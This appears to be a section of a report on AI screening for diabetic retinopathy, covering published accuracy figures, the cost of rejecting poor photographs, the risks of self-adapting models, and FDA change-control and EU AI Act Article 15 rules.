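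Most of this evidence comes from studies that Google's own staff helped to write. It also concerns only one system. Others have done much worse, so a health service can't assume that one system's good record applies to a competitor's. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several algorithms for use in India's public health service and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. The algorithm it judged best overall had a sensitivity of 68.3%. By contrast, *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review from late 2025, includes another Indian system that reached 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity in 5,029 people.

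Accuracy also does not show that patients benefit. Yuan and Lee (2022) called advantages such as better attendance at referral appointments "implied but unproven" in their comment on the Thai study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. They also pointed out that a poorer country may not have enough specialists to treat the patients a faster system finds. The live Thai study referred 31.5% of its patients because of disease, ungradable photographs or poor vision.

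### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sight-threatening disease (the numbers are invented). The system makes most of its mistakes on bad photographs.

| Photograph | Patients | With disease | Disease missed if graded | Healthy patients flagged if graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 36 | 1 | 30 |
| Blurred | 120 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Very poor | 80 | 6 | 3 | 14 |

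The clinic refers every patient whose photograph the system flags or rejects. "Healthy" here means free of sight-threatening disease, so a healthy patient who is referred makes an unnecessary trip.

| Rule | Photographs rejected | Disease missed | Needless journeys | Sensitivity on graded photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade everything | 0 | 6 | 56 | 88% |
| Reject very poor photographs | 80 | 3 | 116 | 93% |
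| Also reject blurred ones | 200 | 1 | 216 | 97% |

Rejecting the very poor photographs prevents three missed cases and causes 60 more needless journeys, or 20 for each case. Also rejecting the blurred ones prevents two more missed cases at a price of 50 journeys each. In general, if a group of photographs has $h$ healthy patients, of whom the system would flag $f$ anyway, and $m$ missed cases, then rejecting the group is worthwhile when

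$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed case}}{\text{cost of a needless journey}}>\frac{h-f}{m}.$$

Fifty journeys may be justified, since Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. But someone has to make that decision, and the usual accuracy figures would not show that there is one to make. A study that counts only graded photographs leaves out the journeys, so the strictest rule looks best in the last column of the table.

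The calculation also assumes that every referred patient goes to a specialist. Suppose instead that 90% go when the system has found disease, but only 50% go when told that their photograph was unusable. An average of 39.6, 39.9 and 38.5 of the 50 patients with disease then reach a specialist under the three rules. The strictest rule gives the lowest number, even though it would miss the least disease if every referred patient went.

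Nobody seems to know how many patients attend a referral made because the system rejected their photograph. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis, found that AI screening made patients more likely to attend a referral, but the studies it combined lacked data on ungradable photographs. A pilot study in northern India, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, sent patients with such photographs to the district hospital and telephoned participants a month later to ask whether they had gone. Programmes that refer everyone whose photographs they can't grade should make the same follow-up calls.

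Clinics can also have specialists read the rejected photographs, so that fewer patients have to travel. If the specialists could grade 37% of the 200 rejected photographs, as people could in India, about 70 healthy patients would be spared the journey. The specialists would read 200 photographs instead of the 1,000 they would read without the system.

Better photographs help even more. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a Sri Lankan study of handheld cameras, found that in 31.0% of patients, at least one of two doctors judged at least one eye ungradable. This fell to 11.4% after patients were given drops to widen their pupils. The Indian programme uses drops when ordinary photographs fail. The drops take time and blur the patient's sight for some hours, but a second trip is a greater burden.

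### Why the system shouldn't simply adapt itself

Lighting and cameras differ between clinics, and a test-time adaptation method could adjust the system to them during use. Two features of screening make this risky.

Serious disease is rare. In the Indian sample, 3.7% of gradable photographs showed severe or proliferative retinopathy. A random batch of 64 such photographs would contain two or three cases on average, and about one batch in eleven would contain none. A method that trains on its own confident predictions would learn mostly from healthy eyes, and might drift towards classifying every eye as healthy.

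The other is that a clinic would take a long time to notice. To measure sensitivity for severe disease on 100 cases, specialists would have to grade about 2,700 usable photographs. Brant and colleagues sampled roughly 400 photographs a quarter, which at the Indian rate would include about 13 severe cases. If sensitivity had fallen to 90%, there would still be a one-in-four chance that none of the 13 was missed. If each clinic's copy adapted separately, each copy would need its own check.

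Brant and colleagues warn that even an update meant to improve a system may make it worse. Regulators approve a medical system based on tests of a particular version, and those test results no longer describe the system once its weights have changed.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance, which became final in December 2024, asks for three parts:

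1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled.

A plan for an eye-screening system might allow the manufacturer to retrain the part that judges photograph quality whenever clinics buy a new camera. The protocol might require 3,000 photographs from that camera, graded by specialists, and forbid release if sensitivity for severe disease fell below 95% or if rejections rose among older patients. The impact assessment would have to compare the benefit of fewer journeys with the harm of more missed disease, as in the example above. A plan can't turn the device into something else, so adding glaucoma would need a separate application.

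The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites. Adaptation in use is therefore possible in principle, but the manufacturer must specify beforehand what may change, within what limits, and how to check that the result is still safe. Methods such as Tent would have difficulty meeting these conditions because they adjust with every batch and have no labels to check against.

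LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS are the three systems for diabetic retinopathy that have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google's system doesn't have FDA clearance, but it has the European CE mark, which Thailand also accepted.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must state the levels of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

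The article has separate rules for systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". It doesn't forbid them, but developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the article calls feedback loops. They must also take measures against any that remain. For example, a screening system could wrongly call dim photographs healthy and then train on those answers, making the mistake more likely with each round.

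These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment. The later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which is how medical devices come under the Act.

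The table compares the two sets of rules with the five properties.

| Property | Article 15 | US change control plans |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | Explicit | Implicit in the tests a new version must pass |
| Unknown detection | Implicit in resilience to errors and in backup plans | Implicit, if the manufacturer includes it in the tests |
| Adaptation under shift | Explicit only about feedback loops | The main subject |
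| Learning from few labels | No mention | No mention |
| Adversarial insensitivity | Explicit | Mainly a matter for separate cybersecurity guidance |

Article 15 explicitly requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It doesn't specify the size of perturbation a system must withstand or a minimum robust accuracy. The evaluation by Brant and colleagues included no tampered photographs.

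Article 15 doesn't specifically require a manufacturer to declare how many inputs its system rejects, so a system could have a declared sensitivity of 97% and still send a fifth of patients away ungraded. The article does say that robustness may come from backup or fail-safe plans, and having specialists review rejected photographs seems to be one such plan. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its three main terms, so much depends on the standards and checklists that fill in the details. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, one such checklist, calls for documented error rates and limits and for tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, which for eye screening should include dark rooms and old cameras.

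### What standards and certification guidance add

The ISO draft standard on neural networks is more specific than Article 15 about how to test robustness and also covers networks that keep learning in use.

Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars have mostly avoided systems that keep learning in use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, considers only models whose training ends before the system enters service. The group called this a reasonable first step towards certification, but still found seven main challenges, including robustness, verifiability and whether the training data represent real use. The paper does not cover cybersecurity, although its chapter on robustness discusses adversarial examples.

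*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains why older safety standards are hard to apply. Under those standards, engineers write a full specification and test the software against it, but nobody can specify every way a diseased retina might look in a photograph. The paper cites an analysis which found that about 40% of the software safety methods used for cars don't apply to machine learning models.

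One idea that does carry over from those standards is to monitor a system while it runs. Mohseni and colleagues caution that a network's own probabilities can't guarantee a warning before it fails. In a screening clinic, the rejection rate is also useful, because staff can track it daily without labels. If it jumps from the usual 15% of photographs to 30%, someone should check the lamp, the lens and the nurse's training before anyone considers retraining the model. A steady rate is weaker evidence, because the system can keep accepting photographs that it has begun to grade wrongly, and only specialists' grades on a regular sample would reveal that.
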